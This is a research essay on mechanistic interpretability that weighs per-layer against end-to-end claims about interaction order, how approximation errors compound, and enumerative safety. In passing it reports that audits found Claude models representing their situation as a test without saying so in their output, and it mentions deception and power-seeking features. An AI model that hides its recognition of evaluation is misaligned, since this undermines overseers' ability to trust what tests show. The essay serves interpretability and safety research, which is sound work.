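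## Should a low-order claim be made per layer or end to end?

A claim about how a network computes should be made per layer, and a claim about what it will do should be made end to end. Many researchers hope to predict behaviour by understanding every step and then reasoning about the whole. To do that, they need to know how the errors in the steps combine, which they can't learn by checking the steps one by one.

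### The case for layerwise claims

The argument for per-layer claims assumes that a network's mechanisms lie in its layers. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it, so an account of the mechanism has to name the intermediate features. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field's task as producing explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An end-to-end polynomial contains no intermediate steps, so it is not a mechanistic explanation even if it predicts every output.

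The second premise is that layerwise lists are shorter. Suppose each layer has 1,000 features and each of four layers combines them in pairs. Each layer has 499,500 possible pairs, so with one target feature per layer, there are about 2 million pairs to check across the four layers. End to end, the order can reach $2^4 = 16$, and 1,000 features have about $4 \times 10^{34}$ subsets of sixteen. If all 1,000 features in each layer are targets, both counts are 1,000 times larger.

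This advantage depends on the end-to-end order being high. If the order were two, the end-to-end list would have 499,500 pairs, a quarter of the layerwise total, but at order three it would have 166 million triples. These figures also count possible terms, most of which may be zero. The parity of sixteen bits, for example, has a single end-to-end term. So the layerwise list mainly helps someone who has to search for unknown interactions or rule them out.

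Even layerwise lists can be too long to read. A layer with a million features has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs for each target. The list is manageable only if each target depends on few features. For example, a target that depends on twenty features has 190 pairs.

The last premise is that we can check each step separately and then reason from the steps to the whole. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that for small enough circuits, questions about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. He thinks that with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model into statements about its circuits. He compares this to computer programs, which reduce to assembly instructions even though programmers rarely work at that level.

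This premise is the weakest, because one can know every step exactly and still not understand the whole. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, has tried to understand completely. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and has to find the position of the second largest. It applies the same layer of 16 neurons at every step:

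$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_{t-1} + W^{hi} x_t).$$

The network has 432 parameters, all of them visible, and its layerwise description fits on one line. But this short, correct description of each step was not enough for ARC to fully understand the network, despite substantial effort. The largest one that the team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The neurons may be the wrong variables, and a better choice of features could make the network easier to understand.

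### The case for end-to-end claims

The opposing argument is that a claim meant to answer a safety question must cover the whole map from input to output. Safety questions concern behaviour, such as whether a model will ever lie to its users, and behaviour is a property of that map. Low order in each layer barely restricts the map, since steps of order two can be combined to compute any function of bits.

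The conclusion is right, but a low end-to-end order wouldn't necessarily answer the question. If the low order were exact, it would help a great deal, because Nisan and Szegedy's theorem would then rule out rare exceptions. But researchers measure order at a tolerance, which is an average over some distribution of inputs. Olah notes that machine learning normally deals with such averages, whereas safety requires claims about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Finding the worst input can be hard even when every step is simple.

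Sampling has the same weakness. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts misses it 99 percent of the time. This is a reason to want layerwise knowledge even if one cares only about behaviour. ARC's standard for an explanation combines the two levels. Hilton counts a model as explained to the extent that one can estimate its loss or accuracy by deduction from its structure, without running it on examples. ARC compares the error of this estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Hilton thinks that merely matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

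It is also unclear where the "end" is. Most end-to-end measurements cover one pass through the network, which produces one token, but an agent runs the network thousands of times and feeds its own text back in. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contrasts a single pass, which is a bounded computation, with a language model with access to external memory, which can in principle carry out any computation. The paper argues that safety is not compositional, meaning that safe parts can form an unsafe system. Its results concern agents and don't apply directly to the layers of one network, but they imply that an end-to-end claim about one pass covers only one step of the agent.

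### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that if researchers could list every feature of a model, they might be able to show that certain dangerous mechanisms are absent, a hope called enumerative safety. Olah presents it as a way to say something about all of a model's behaviour, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, reports features for deception, power seeking, unsafe code and dangerous information in Claude 3 Sonnet. Activating or suppressing such features changed the model's outputs as one would expect. But any model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel. The paper advises against judging the model more dangerous just because these features exist, and suggests studying the circuits they take part in.

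Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem. They suggested claims such as "no deception feature takes part in this circuit", which are claims about interactions. Enumerative safety therefore requires a list of interactions as well as a list of features, and low layerwise order would keep the list of interactions short enough to search. In the example with 1,000 features per layer and all of them as targets, the list has about 2 billion pairs. A computer could check all of these, but it could not check $4 \times 10^{37}$ subsets of sixteen.

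Even a full list of pairs leaves two gaps. First, the dictionary may lack a feature, and the list would then omit all of that feature's interactions. Second, an inspector who approves each pair separately may not notice what the pairs do together. In a tree of XORs, for example, all the gates look the same and equally harmless, whatever the output controls. Ruling out a behaviour would require showing that no chain of listed interactions produces it, which is the end-to-end question again.

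### Researchers' views on complete reverse engineering

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from complete lists. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One case study that influenced him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

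A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Meanwhile, the need for partial answers has grown, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and people need to know why a model misbehaved in a particular case.

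Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a vector of a model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. This method can detect a problem on one prompt, but it does not show which features act jointly or what happens on untried prompts.

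Writing in a personal capacity, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects a real understanding of mechanisms to carry over to future models better than methods that work for unknown reasons. He also sees progress since 2022, when explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models trained from scratch to have sparse connections. Gao concedes that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

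A reader of Gao's post objected that any answer about a model would need an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Such an argument is hard to make because some parts of a network compensate for damage to others. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the related doubt that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

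Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* takes the most optimistic recent view. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. If the original neurons can serve as the variables, a layerwise claim can avoid the errors a transcoder introduces. But a neuron with a clear job can still have a high interaction order. Small gaps in understanding also compound in long computations. If 97 percent of neurons are understandable and a computation uses 20 at random, there is about a 54 percent chance that all 20 are understandable.

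None of these positions is based on measurements of interaction order. The teams changed course because of cost, time and urgency, so their decisions are not evidence that layers have high order.

### How errors add up across layers

Suppose a researcher replaces every layer with a low-order approximation and runs them in sequence. Let $e_\ell$ be the distance between the true vector and the approximate one after layer $\ell$. The next layer can amplify this distance by at most a factor $K$, and its own approximation adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

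$$e_{\ell+1} \le K e_\ell + \varepsilon .$$

The error starts at zero, so after $L$ layers

$$e_L \le \varepsilon\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1} .$$

With an error of 0.01 and amplification of up to 1.5 per layer, the error bound after ten layers is 1.13. If the true vector has length 1, answering zero would give an error of 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the approximation is any better than that.

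| Amplification per layer | Bound after 10 layers | Bound after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 3,835 |

When layers amplify errors, the earliest errors contribute the most to the final error. In the ten-layer example, the first layer's error passes through nine more layers and contributes $0.01 \times 1.5^9 = 0.38$, about a third of the total. To guarantee a final error of at most 0.05, every layer would have to be accurate to within 0.00044.

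The units are easy to confuse here. An order at a tolerance allows a share of the variance, which is a squared distance. If the vector typically lies at distance 1 from its mean, an unexplained variance of 1 percent corresponds to an error of 0.1, ten times the error in the example. Ten such layers give a bound of 1 even without amplification. A report that every layer has order two at a tolerance of 1 percent therefore guarantees very little about ten layers in sequence. (Since the variance is an average, the error on a particular input can also be larger than 0.1.)

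The inequality also requires the error $\varepsilon$ to hold on the inputs that the approximate layers pass to one another, but researchers usually fit each layer on vectors from the original model. One can use the error on the original vectors instead, but then $K$ has to be the amplification of the approximate layers. This can be large, because a polynomial that fits well on the inputs it was fitted on can grow very steeply outside them.

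### When errors cancel or shrink

The bound assumes all errors point in the most harmful direction. If they are independent and nothing amplifies them, ten errors of 0.01 typically add up to $0.01\sqrt{10} \approx 0.032$ instead of 0.10.

Layers can also leave most of an error unamplified. Suppose every layer stretches the same one direction out of 1,000 by a factor of 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. Only about a thousandth of a random error's squared length lies along that direction. After nine more layers, the first error typically grows from 0.01 to 0.016, compared with 0.38 in the worst case, where the error lies entirely along the stretched direction.

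Residual connections keep $K$ close to 1 when each layer makes only a small change. If the term a layer adds to its input changes by at most 5 percent of any change in that input, $K$ is at most 1.05, and the bound after ten layers is 0.13.

Thresholds can remove errors completely. If $s$ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ is still zero. Digital electronics relies on a stronger version of this effect, in which every gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1. A network with such features could have a huge $K$, because a tiny change near the threshold flips the output, yet pass on no error for typical inputs.

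The errors of low-order approximations may not cancel much across layers, because they are often systematic. If every layer in an amplification chain underestimates its feature by 1 percent, ten layers lose almost 10 percent. Dropping the three-way term from each step of recursive majority loses a quarter of the remaining variance at every layer. The directions a network amplifies are probably also the ones it uses most, and the missing joint terms could lie along those directions.

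In the attribution graphs for Anthropic's models, the predicted sizes of changes were sometimes badly wrong after several layers. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of that year's best sparse autoencoders at a single layer made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which could make the loss worse. Dictionaries have improved since then, but the only way to know the combined error is to run all the approximations together and measure it.

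### What a complete claim includes

Consider the claim "Mistral-7B handles subject-verb agreement with low-order interactions." It could be about one layer or all of them, and no result could clearly refute it. The experiments by Ma and colleagues supply enough detail to complete it:

| Item | Completed claim |
|---|---|
| Variables | The 16 most active sparse autoencoder features at one token position in layer 24 |
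| Output | Score of the correct verb form minus score of the wrong one |
| Input distribution | 1,000 agreement prompts, with each feature kept or removed with probability 1/2 and everything else fixed |
| Order | One |
| Unexplained variance | 2.4 percent for the median prompt |
| Layers and features | Roughly the last quarter of the network as a single map, with 16 features varying |
| The tool's own error | Fitting on 256 subsets inflates the residual by about 7 percent; the autoencoder's reconstruction error stays in the vector |

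The separate effects of these 16 features explain about 98 percent of the variance in the verb score for a typical prompt when random subsets of them are removed at layer 24. Someone could refute this claim by repeating the measurement. The claim does not cover the first three quarters of the network or give an interaction order for any single layer.

In a layerwise version of the claim, the variables would be the features entering each layer, the outputs would be the features leaving it, and each layer would have its own unexplained variance. The tool's own error would matter more, because a transcoder replaces part of the computation, whereas Ma and colleagues leave the original layers in place. The claim would also need the unexplained variance of the final output when all the approximations run in sequence, because otherwise it would cover only the separate steps.

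Leaving out an item can make compatible claims seem to disagree. Shi and colleagues note that bounds on superposition that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. They also rank claims about a feature on a scale, from its mere presence in the network to an explanation of the computation. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The Mistral claim meets that requirement but doesn't explain how the later layers produce the effect.

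The input distribution is the item most likely to change the answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work on interpretable neurons, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Results on ordinary text may not carry over to those situations. A mathematician who read Gao's post asked whether there could be a good explanation for every small region of the data but no global one. Interaction order gives a simple example. The function "if $x_1$ then $x_2$, else $x_3$" has order one when $x_1$ is fixed, whether on or off, but order two over all inputs, because the choice between regions is then part of the computation.

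A complete claim should also include a comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. The rotated features in Ma and colleagues' experiments are one such alternative. Another would be the same measurement on an untrained copy of the network. If that copy had an equally low order, the low order would come from the architecture rather than from training.

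### Claims over blocks of layers

Between single layers and the whole network, one can make claims about blocks of several layers. Each block has stated features at its start and end, and the claim gives the order of the map between them. The number of possible interactions depends strongly on the size of the blocks. For 1,000 features, pairwise layers and one target per map:

| Description | Highest possible order | Sets of that size |
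|---|---|---|
| Four single layers | 2 | 2 million |
| Two blocks of two layers | 4 | 83 billion |
| One block of four layers | 16 | $4 \times 10^{34}$ |

Blocks can still be useful, despite comparing poorly by this count, if the order at a tolerance grows much more slowly than the maximum order, as it does when each layer changes the stream only a little. If each block of two layers had order two at an acceptable tolerance, the two blocks together would have only 1 million pairs, half as many as the four layers. The results for Mistral suggest that blocks can have such a low order on some tasks, since a quarter of that network has order one at a tolerance of 5 percent.

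Blocks also reduce the number of places where approximation errors enter. In the ten-layer example, five layers with an error of 0.01 each have a combined error bound of 0.13. If a direct fit to those five layers has a smaller error than that, the block description is better. If each of two five-layer blocks has an error of 0.05, the bound after ten layers is 0.43, compared with 1.13 for ten separate layers.

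A claim about a block also has the advantage of making skipped steps explicit, because it is not meant to describe what happens inside the block. A cross-layer transcoder can leave out a real intermediate result without any sign of it in the graph.

The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, is an extreme example of summarising many layers at once. It averages slopes over many token positions to get a single linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each, and combine these with learned weights that mostly discard the poor clusters. Their version finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably. This shows that a map of order one can be a useful summary, but not that the layers have order one, because averaged slopes can miss joint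 effects and the learned weights select the cases in which the readout works.

The main objection to blocks is that their boundaries may be arbitrary. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as a separate circuit, and that this is a central problem rather than an implementation detail. A researcher could also try many boundaries and report only the ones that give the lowest order. Fixing the boundaries in advance or reporting the result for every possible starting layer would prevent this.

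A block can also hide the intermediate step that people most want to see. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" and "Austin" both become readable between layers 20 and 28 of Gemma-3-4B, so a description of that block could connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without mentioning Texas. That would be a serious loss for a safety question about hidden reasoning.

Attention adds a practical difficulty because a block that includes attention layers can combine features from different token positions, so the same feature at two positions counts as two variables. With 16 features at each of 100 positions, there are 1,600 variables, about 1.3 million pairs, and far more triples. Analyzing an MLP layer requires only the features at one position. A researcher could vary the features at a few positions and hold the rest fixed, but the claim would then have to name those positions, and any interactions with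 the fixed features would go unmeasured.
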